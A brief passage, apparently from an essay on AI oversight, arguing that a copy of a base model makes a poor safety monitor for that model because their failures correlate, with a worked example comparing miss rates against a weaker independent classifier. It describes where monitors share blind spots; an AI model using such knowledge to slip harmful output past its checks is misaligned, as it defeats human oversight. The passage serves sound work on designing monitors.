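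These studies measure one model's failures at two tasks, not whether two different models fail together. Evidence on different models comes from studies such as Kohli's, in which nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

Average accuracy can therefore be a poor basis for choosing a guide. Suppose a copy of the base model misses 5% of harmful responses written by other models, but 60% of those the base model writes because it doesn't recognise the harm. A weaker classifier that misses 20% of harmful responses from any source would catch 80% of that second group, twice as many as the copy.
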